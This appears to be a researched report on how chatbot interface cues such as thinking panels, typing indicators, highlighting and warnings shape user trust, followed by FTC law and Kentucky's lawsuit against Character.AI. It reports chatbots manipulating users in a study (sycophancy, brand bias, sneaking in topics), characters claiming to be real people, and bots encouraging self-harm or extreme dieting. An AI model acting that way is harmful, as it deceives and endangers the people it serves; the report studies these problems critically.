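A short "thinking" message can change how people see a chatbot even when it doesn't affect the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For some, a panel appeared for five seconds before the advice, with an animation and a sentence or two about the chatbot's aim to offer either empathy or expertise. GPT-4o wrote the panel text and the advice from separate instructions, and the instruction for the advice was the same for everybody.

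People who saw the empathetic panel rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01 among people who saw no panel. The expert panel raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Neither panel significantly changed competence ratings.

Only the groups with a panel had the five-second display, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the panel's words from that of the wait. Participants commented on both. One said that when the chatbot "paused to think", the conversation felt "more real and human". Another said the expert panel confirmed that the information came from sources the chatbot considered reliable. But the panel only stated an aim to rely on good evidence, and the chatbot had not looked anything up.

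That comment shows how a "thinking" panel can counteract an error warning. The warning that the answer may be wrong is in small print, while the claim that the chatbot relies on established knowledge is larger and animated. The panel also disappointed some people, who expected more than the brief advice that followed, and a few found it patronising or slow. Cox and colleagues mention an earlier mental health chatbot that replaced the usual typing indicator with lines such as "That makes me sad", which made it seem more empathetic. As with the companion apps, telling users that the chatbot is an AI would not correct its claim to feel sad.

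#### Whether visible reasoning helps people spot errors

Palod and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave participants eight difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished school but mostly could not solve such problems themselves, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

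| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces made people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". The figures do not support this for wrong answers, which people accepted about equally often whether they saw a full trace or only the answer. The trace appears to have helped them recognise right answers. The abstract's claim better fits the one-sided argument, where acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers.

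All these comparisons are imprecise because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments on both sides. The rise from 60.4% to 75.0% with the full trace is about twice the standard error, so it is somewhat more credible.

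Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found the explanation helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers as correct, although only about half were, and their judgement was right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and their judgement was right 66.7% of the time. This is a correlation, and people who already believe an answer may find its explanation more helpful. Still, it suggests that feeling able to follow the reasoning is a poor reason to skip checking the answer.

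On this evidence, a company should not replace an error warning with visible reasoning, since people who saw a full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. It also has little reason to remove the reasoning. Palod and colleagues tested people who could not check the answers, but an expert who reads a trace may find the exact step where it goes wrong.

### Mistaken identity and missed errors

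Most of these experiments measured social presence, satisfaction or perceived quality, which don't show whether a timing cue makes people forget an AI disclosure. In the laboratory study of delays, all participants knew beforehand that they would talk to a chatbot, and Tan and colleagues called their chatbot an AI assistant. Zhou and Hu hid the chatbot's identity, but their ratings measured how human-like each partner seemed, not whether users believed a person was typing.

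Researchers could test this with the same kind of experiment as for verification badges. Half the participants would see typing dots, the other half would see a loading icon, and everyone would see the same AI disclosure.

Evidence on missed errors is nearly as thin. Palod and colleagues counted them, but they asked participants to judge every answer and paid them for correct judgments, which gave them a strong reason to be suspicious. Nobody asks users to do this in everyday use, so they may miss more errors than the participants did. A study could show people the same wrong answers after 2 and 9 seconds and also use Yazan and colleagues' browser extension, which recorded the pages people opened, to test whether the longer wait makes people less likely to look the answers up.

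## Designs that prompt users to check

An identical footer under every answer can't help users decide which answers to check. Designers have tried to help by marking doubtful words, including statements of uncertainty in answers, describing the questions the model tends to get wrong, and making users think before they see its advice. Most of the best-known experiments predate 2025 and used much weaker models than today's, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

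### Highlighting doubtful words

A language model assigns a probability to each token before choosing one. If it gives a car's cargo space as 47.2 cubic feet, software can look up the probability of the token "47" and colour the number red when that probability is low. The user then sees which part of the answer to check.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested this in 2023 (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. In a first experiment without highlighting, 90 people used ordinary web search or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI group took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the web search group, and did equally well on four easy pairs. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo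 space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the web search group. Both groups still rated their results equally reliable.

The second experiment had 120 participants and used GPT-3, an even older model. One group saw plain text, and another saw any measurement with a probability of 50% or less marked in red. A third group also saw the other measurements marked in green.

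| Display | Correct choice when the model tended to err |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Highlighting worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those whose first question compared both cars in full, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without highlighting. Asking these questions took them some extra time.

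The experiment's conditions favoured highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues chose an error to which the model tended to assign low probability, so the red mark usually appeared on the error. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so a second query could easily correct the error. In a real chat, asking the same model again may produce the same mistake.

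### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer

Highlighting worked less well in a later experiment with GPT-4o, where participants had no way to check the marked words. Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024) gave 400 participants two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. They could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers asked them not to use other sources.

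One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that always ended with a request to verify it. A third saw advice with words marked in pink or red if the model had given them a low probability. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", an argument or calculation that led up to the result without stating it.

The table covers the logic questions and includes only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Advice counts as good if following it would have corrected a mistake.

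| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62. It did better than general notices did in most other experiments, perhaps because the disclaimer was part of the advice and readers had just worked out their own answer. But the result is fragile, because it was only just significant (p = 0.04) among dozens of comparisons, and no design improved the ratio for the bean jars. The groups also did not differ significantly in the share of logic questions they finally got right.

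Highlighting made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the advice is good. If q is the share of good advice, the share of right decisions about whether to follow it is:

plain advice: 0.66q + 0.44(1 − q)

highlighting: 0.52q + 0.62(1 − q)

Highlighting leads to slightly more right decisions than no highlighting when half the advice is good (57% compared with 55%), but fewer when 90% is good (53% compared with 64%). The two are equal when about 56% of the advice is good. These figures are rough, because the drop in following good advice was not statistically significant. But they show why a design that helps people use an unreliable model may lead to worse decisions with a more reliable one.

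Participants rated all three designs as less helpful than plain advice. Highlighting also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and of how confident it made them. The implicit answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the beans, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

When an interface highlights uncertain text in red, a highlighted number gives a car buyer something specific to look up. Highlighting is less useful in a logical argument, partly because a word can have a low probability when a synonym would have made the same point. Spatharioti and colleagues cite programming research in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability.

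### Doubt in the answer's own words

A model can also express uncertainty in words instead of a colour code. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions. Expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, made participants less likely to rely on wrong answers and more accurate overall.

The exact words can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of how models express uncertainty, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates:

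| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences between phrases could therefore be chance, but the range from 4% to 96% is far too wide for that. If a model says "I'm not sure" before answers that are right a hypothetical 60% of the time, users who ignore nearly all of those answers miss a lot of correct information.

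The newest large test found much weaker effects. In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Some answers carried a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. They did little better at telling right answers from wrong ones, such as advice to water a snake plant every day.

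Warren and colleagues asked participants for their opinions of a single screenshot and gave them no decision to make, so the results don't refute Kim, Liao and colleagues. The effects of the confidence indicators appeared weaker for the medical question, although people say health is among the subjects where they most want to know about uncertainty.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight young AI users suggest one reason confidence scores are hard to use. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". For that user, "85% confident" would be a reason not to check. An instruction such as "Look up this dose before you take it" is much harder to misread that way.

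### Descriptions of where a system fails

A company can also warn users about the kinds of question its system often gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such warnings "behavior descriptions" in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They tested these descriptions with 225 people who used AI to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions could improve people's accuracy by helping them spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate.

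For the car search tool, a behavior description might be "This tool often gives cargo space with the rear seats up." Buyers would then know which figure to check and what the mistake looks like, and the software wouldn't have to detect uncertainty in a particular answer.

Descriptions of where a chatbot tends to be wrong can save users a lot of effort. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them about drug doses. Of those 100, 30 are wrong, as are 18 of the other 900. A user who checks only the dose answers would cover 30 of the 48 errors, while one who checks 100 answers at random would cover about five on average.

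Cabrera and colleagues studied systems that each did one narrow task, so their weak spots are easier to list than a general chatbot's. A chatbot answers questions on almost anything, and its developer has to retest it after every model change. An outdated description of its weak spots would make people check the wrong answers. The experiment also predates the spread of chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

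### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt the habit of accepting advice automatically. The software can delay its advice or make users commit to their own answer first. According to the literature review in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. Those experiments involved single decisions with earlier kinds of AI, not long chats.

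Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a test with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The designs worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept advice without checking it.

Bo and colleagues made every participant answer alone first, which they acknowledge is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Those who then saw plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions, even though they were paid a bonus for right answers. Thinking first therefore left plenty of over-reliance. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show how much answering first helped.

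Requiring users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's suits some requests better than others. A student can attempt a logic puzzle first, but a person who asks about a drug's side effects may have no answer to give.

### AI Watchdog

In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues presented AI Watchdog, a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns users about manipulation. An animated dog sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects one of five patterns:

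- Sycophancy, such as hollow praise of the user's taste.
- Brand bias, which means describing one product much more warmly than another.
- Anthropomorphization, such as a claim to remember the smell of bread.
- Sneaking, which means introducing a topic the user never raised as if it followed naturally.
- Harmful generation, such as encouraging someone to share clients' names in a presentation.

The researchers tested it on 150 people, in five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot that was instructed to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies. After each of those 10 replies, participants could follow or reject the chatbot's suggestion. Two groups learned about the five patterns beforehand, and one of these groups also wrote an example. Two other groups got a barking dog and a question about the reply that had just appeared. One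 of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to write a response before continuing.

| Group | Followed manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, dismissible | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, written response required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect. A rough calculation from the spread of the results puts the reduction between 8 and 28 percentage points. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the one with the higher price and lower rating. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

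The researchers had predicted that requiring a written response would work best. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers no reason to burden users with writing a response, though it also does not show that doing so makes a warning worse.

People resisted more but showed no sign of recognising manipulation more often. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings did not significantly change flagging or how much manipulation people later reported.

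The program also raised many false alarms. In the dismissible-warning group, it caught nearly nine of the ten planned manipulations per person but also flagged about four other replies, so roughly a third of its alerts were wrong. The measure covered only manipulative suggestions, and the researchers counted unanswered choices as resistance, so the result does not show whether false alarms made people reject good advice. No one actually paid for a bad hotel, and the test lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show whether people would learn to ignore the warnings.

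AI Watchdog is separate from the chatbot, so it does not depend on the chatbot company being willing to warn users. But it has to read the whole conversation, and in the experiment it sent every message to a server the researchers controlled. They want future versions to run on the user's device. They also call for independent audits, since a program that changes people's choices without their noticing could steer them too.

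### Interfaces without human-like cues

Some designers remove features that make a chatbot seem human instead of adding a warning that it isn't. *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes how Chayn, a nonprofit that supports survivors of gender-based violence, came to do this.

In 2017 Chayn launched Little Window, a chatbot that answered questions and directed people to pages on Chayn's website. Text on the screen said the chatbot was not human. Despite this, when Chayn reviewed the chat logs in April 2020, it found that many distressed users thought they were talking to a person, and it took the chatbot offline. These were real users, unlike the paid volunteers in most experiments. Rossi and colleagues do not report how many users made the mistake or where the notice appeared, so the case does not show whether a more prominent notice would have been enough.

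Chayn's newer tool, Survivor AI, launched in 2025 and helps people ask online platforms to remove intimate images shared without their consent. It uses a language model but does not hold a conversation, and a removal request can be written without a named character. The screen lists the steps and shows which ones involve the model. Calming colours are meant to help users feel safe without suggesting that the software cares about them.

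Rossi and colleagues did not measure outcomes for this design, such as how many users understand that Survivor AI is software, finish their requests or feel better supported. The two tools also do different jobs, so even if misunderstandings fell, we could not tell which change caused it. The design is a sensible response to what Chayn saw in its logs, but nobody has yet shown that it works better.

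### A companion screen redesigned

A hypothetical companion app has a character called Mara. The screen shows a photograph of a woman with a blue check mark, and "AI" in small grey letters under the name. A notice at the top scrolls away after a few messages, and three dots move before each reply. When a user asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, the app answers 500 mg twice a day. Warren and colleagues used this wrong answer in their experiment. Their correct version gives a typical starting dose of 100 mg twice a day.

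A redesign could change four parts of the screen:

| Part | New version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Fixed under the name: "Automated character. No person is writing." | Staying in view follows from the layout; the benefit to unsure users is reasoning |
| Badge | No check mark; "Run by" and the company's name | Survey evidence about ordinary accounts; reasoning for chatbots |
| Progress signal | A plain bar labelled "Generating reply" | Reasoning |
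| Health warning | A box above the reply: "This dose may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you take it." | Indirect evidence for the timing; reasoning for health |

The health warning has the best experimental support, though none of it comes from a companion app. The AI Watchdog test suggests that a brief, dismissible warning shown just before a user makes a decision can change that decision. The car experiment suggests that people check more when they can see which figure is doubtful, so the box should mention the dose. Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought that excerpts from sources would make checking easier, so the box could quote the dosage line from the drug's official leaflet. That is better than a link alone, because many users never open links.

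The software needs a rule for when to show the box. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages to Mara are about health, and that a detector recognises 90% of them but wrongly reacts to 2% of the rest. It would show 18 useful warnings and about 20 misplaced ones, so users might start to ignore the box. The company could limit the trigger to messages that mention a drug, a dose or a serious symptom. This would miss some health questions but make the warnings more relevant.

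The other three changes cost little but could make Mara less appealing. Users who want immersion may dislike a permanent line about automation, and the neutral bar may seem cold. The company could keep Mara's name and an obviously drawn picture, since users can still enjoy a character they know is invented. The redesign is meant to keep them from being misled about who is writing.

### Objections to these designs

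Users often dislike extra effort, as the lower ratings in Bo and colleagues' experiment suggest. But car buyers who saw highlighting did not rate the tool significantly lower, although two of the differences came close to significance (p = 0.06). Extra effort also does not always protect users better. AI Watchdog's compulsory response did no better than the dismissible warning. A company can therefore start with the design that requires the least effort and add more only if tests show a benefit.

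A more serious objection is that highlighting and stated doubt work only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Spatharioti and colleagues warn that token probabilities may not match correctness this way, and that training models on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse. A confident error then appears without a red mark, and the user may assume that unmarked text is safe to trust. Topic warnings and behavior descriptions partly avoid this problem because the software only has to detect, for example, that a question is about a drug dose, not whether its answer is right.

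Changing the model may also do more than changing the interface. If the app has the leaflet's dosage line, the company can have the model check its answer against that line and give 100 mg in the first place. Addressing flattery probably requires changing the model too, because a banner hardly altered a flattering chatbot's influence. Users will still need warnings if the answers improve, because they may have stopped looking for errors, and any that remain may be harder to spot.

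Some problems need changes to both the model and the interface. The company should train the model to answer truthfully when a user asks whether Mara is real, and keep the fixed label for users who never ask.

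## United States law on disclosures that design contradicts

American law mostly lets companies decide where to put a chatbot's warning, apart from rules such as New York's reminder law. A company can still be liable if the screen as a whole misleads people. The main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and most states have a similar law.

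### How the FTC judges deception

The FTC set out its test in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It includes a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers are behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
- The misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

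A picture, name or layout can mislead just as a sentence can, so the FTC looks at the overall impression. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in a comment to the agency that the FTC also does not have to show that a particular consumer was deceived.

The reasonable consumer falls somewhere between an expert and an extremely gullible person. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or people who are seriously ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a minority of consumers. In a 1973 case against the tyre maker Firestone, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

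By that measure, leaving out an AI label is not always deceptive. In the British policy experiment, 98% of people who saw no label knew they had talked with an AI. A persona with a human name in a private inbox might mislead many more, but nobody has measured how many. Mistaking the AI for a person would usually be material, since it can affect whether someone confides a secret, pays for a subscription or, like Thongbue Wongbandue, sets out to meet the character.

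Accurate fine print may not correct a misleading impression. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed out cheques, usually for $3.50. Fine print on the back said that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to pay monthly for internet access. About 225,000 people and businesses cashed them, but fewer than 1% of those billed ever logged on. The appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was accurate.

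The log-on figure was good evidence that customers had not understood what they were buying. A chat company's records might contain similar evidence, such as users asking a character for its address, although some of those users would be playing along.

### The "clear and conspicuous" test

A disclosure can prevent deception if people notice and understand it. The FTC calls such a disclosure "clear and conspicuous", and its staff explained the test for websites and phones in *.com Disclosures* (2013). The table applies the test's main factors to an AI disclosure that appears at the top of a persona's chat and scrolls away after a few messages.

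| Factor | What the FTC asks | The scrolling notice |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Is it close to the claim it qualifies? | Close to the greeting, far from a later "I'm real" |
| Prominence | Do its size and colour make it easy to notice? | Depends on the design; small grey text does badly |
| Placement | Can people use the product without seeing it? | Hard to miss in a new chat, easy to miss in one that reopens at the newest message |
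| Distraction | Does anything else draw attention away? | The picture, the badge and each new message may |
| Repetition | Do people see it again when they need it? | No |
| Wording | Will the intended audience understand it? | A full sentence probably works; the letters "AI" may not |

The notice works best at the start of a conversation. If only the name and picture could mislead, one plain sentence beside them might be enough. The notice is much less effective when the misleading claim appears forty messages later.

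According to the guidance, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one, even if the disclosure is well placed. A company whose disclosure contradicts its claim has to change the claim. By that reasoning, a persistent banner would not excuse a chatbot that tells a confused user it is a real person. The FTC's 2023 endorsement guides similarly say that an online disclosure should be unavoidable and that nothing else in the message should contradict it.

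The FTC wrote both documents about advertising, so a company could argue that a chatbot's reply is not an advertisement. That would be only a partial defense, because Section 5 covers business practices in general.

### From web pages to chatbots

In September 2022, FTC staff applied the same ideas to interfaces in *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. The report describes four kinds of dark pattern: designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. A chat product can create a false belief with a staged typing indicator, for instance, or hide important information by showing a warning only after a click.

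One of the report's examples is LendingClub, a lender that the FTC alleged had promised "no hidden fees" while mentioning an up-front fee behind a small icon that borrowers had to click. LendingClub settled for $18 million in 2021. A health warning behind "Show more" is similarly hidden, but the comparison is limited because LendingClub's hidden text contradicted an express promise about fees.

In May 2023, the FTC published *The Luring Test*, a post about chatbots by its attorney Michael Atleson. He warned that people may trust a chatbot too much because it seems impartial or human, and that companies could exploit this trust to steer them into harmful decisions about money, health or work. He also wrote that people should know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine.

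The FTC has settled two related cases. In 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of sending users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from real people. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company paid $193,000 and may not claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer. Both orders are relevant to a company that lets a persona pose as a therapist, but neither settled whether a warning on the same screen would have been enough.

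In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies approve characters, make money from engagement and test for harm, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

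### The FTC's proposal and investigation in 2026

On 1 July 2026, the FTC addressed a different kind of deception in a draft policy, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that a company may deceive users if it secretly steers a model's answers away from what users expect, even to comply with a state law. The draft mainly targets undisclosed ideological aims. Its premise is that people can reasonably expect a chatbot to try to answer truthfully, according to a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

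Under the draft, a company could avoid deception by telling users about the model's real aims, but it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). The disclosure would also have to be strong enough to counter any contrary impression from marketing or product design, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC frames AI output steering as a potential Section 5 risk* (2026) explains. A notice shown once at the top of a chat would have trouble meeting that standard.

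Under the FTC's draft policy statement on AI accuracy, hallucinations would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026). But FKKS's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) points out that the draft quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence that they promise reliable answers. An advertisement that promises expert answers could therefore weaken a footer that tells users to check them.

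The FTC took comments until 31 July and did not say whether or when it would issue a final version. Even a final version would have limited force, because policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive FTC proposes policy on AI accuracy suppression* (2026). The draft also suggests that federal law may override conflicting state laws. This seems unlikely to apply to New York's reminder law, which requires companies to tell users something true.

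On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026)). The inquiry began in the summer and covers possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reports by CBS and ABC. Neither broadcaster said what conduct the agency was examining, so the inquiry may not concern how companies display warnings.

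These documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Type | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | *.com Disclosures*, the dark patterns report, *The Luring Test* | Explains how the agency or its staff read the law |
| Proposed guidance | The July 2026 draft | Shows what the agency may adopt |
| Inquiry | The 2025 information orders, the 2026 investigation | Can force companies to answer, but finds no violation |
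| Complaint | Kentucky's case against Character Technologies | Makes allegations that a court has yet to judge |
| Final order | NGL, DoNotPay | Binds the company it names, with penalties for disobeying |

### Kentucky's complaint against Character Technologies

Kentucky has made the argument about contradicted disclosures in court. On 8 January 2026, its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the product deceives users, harms children and collects their data without parental consent.

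#### The design and the disclaimer

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's human-like design "intentionally deceives users into believing that the chatbot is a real person". It points to simulated emotions, voice calls, and characters that call themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. It also criticises the app's age checks and content filters as weak. As evidence that users were fooled, it reproduces App Store reviews from August 2024, taken from an earlier lawsuit. These reviews can show that some people were confused, but not how many.

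Kentucky's complaint quotes the company as saying, "Characters are good at pretending to be real", and presents the line as marketing. The line comes from a help page for users who wondered whether they were chatting with a real person. The page could help Kentucky because it suggests that the company knew about the confusion, but it could also help the company because anyone who found the page could read that the characters were only pretending.

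Character.AI had a disclaimer in its chats. Kentucky alleges, citing Common Sense Media's tests, that the characters "may contradict, and therefore negate, this disclosure" by claiming to be genuine. Kentucky objects to what the characters say, not to the disclaimer's size or position. This objection closely matches the FTC's rule that a disclosure cannot cure a false claim.

The complaint also describes changes to the company's warnings. In October 2024, on the day the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued over his death, the company announced a revised disclaimer on every chat and a notification after an hour's use. In December it promised a more prominent disclaimer, with a stronger warning against relying on characters for professional advice. Kentucky calls the October measures insufficient and objects that in December the company kept characters with professional titles instead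 of banning them.

In another example, a reporter using an account registered to a 16-year-old talked with a character that encouraged extreme dieting. According to the complaint, a warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation. A prominent warning shown that late would have had the same problem.

#### The laws Kentucky invokes

The complaint has five counts. The first two rely on the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, which bans "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive" practices. The others concern a state data protection law, privacy rights and unjust enrichment (profits the company should not be allowed to keep).

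Kentucky's deception count is mainly about the company's own statements that Character.AI was safe, suitable for young people and responsibly moderated. The characters' claims to be human are among the supporting facts, so Kentucky could win this count without a ruling on whether the disclaimer worked.

Kentucky is seeking a court order to stop the practices and a penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation. The penalty depends on the company's state of mind, which does not matter under the FTC's basic deception test. To show that the founders knew the risks, Kentucky points to their earlier work at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that a Google engineer publicly described as sentient in 2022. This is reasonable evidence that the founders knew people could attribute feelings to such software, but weaker evidence that they expected users to mistake it for a human, since the engineer knew it was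 a program.

The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 1,000 misled users (an invented figure) as a separate violation, the total would be $2 million. If it treated the design as one violation, the total would be $2,000.

#### The company's response and the bankruptcy

Character Technologies has said that it prioritises users' safety. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that the company did not immediately comment when Kentucky released an unredacted complaint in October. The previously redacted examples he quotes involve abuse and encouragement of self-harm, and he notes that it is unclear how the chats came about.

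The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address safety and privacy. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer could also weaken a voluntary disclaimer.

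Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company. Federal law generally lets a state continue a consumer protection case, but not collect a money judgment in the usual way. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (7 December 2026) reports no ruling on the allegations in the materials it reviewed.

An earlier ruling may help Kentucky's case against Character.AI. In February 2026, another court in the state refused to dismiss Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, which challenges features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay under the same consumer protection law (State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*). This suggests that Kentucky judges may accept claims about an interface. But the court considered only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, and its ruling does not bind the court hearing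 the Character.AI case.

### What companies can say in their defence

#### Users were told

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it.

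This result does not mean a footer protects a company from every claim. The journalist had access to the real lawsuit and soon established that the answer was false. The court also ruled for OpenAI for other reasons, including a lack of evidence that the company was at fault or that Walters had suffered damage. And ChatGPT's messages supported the warning, while Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's characters contradicted its warning.

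#### The characters are fiction or protected speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit by Setzer's mother, the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including one under Florida's law against deceptive practices, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*.

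Conway also distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in it, and allowed product liability claims about defects such as the alleged lack of age checks. A notice that scrolls away looks more like a defect, while a character's claim "I'm real" looks closer to expression. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a ruling on how far this distinction goes or whether the allegations were true.

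The defence is strongest for a line that users recognise as part of a story. It is much weaker for a company's own statement that its product is safe, because the Supreme Court has long held that governments may ban misleading commercial speech. Kentucky built its deception count on such statements, which may make the case easier to win but also makes a clear ruling on personas less likely.

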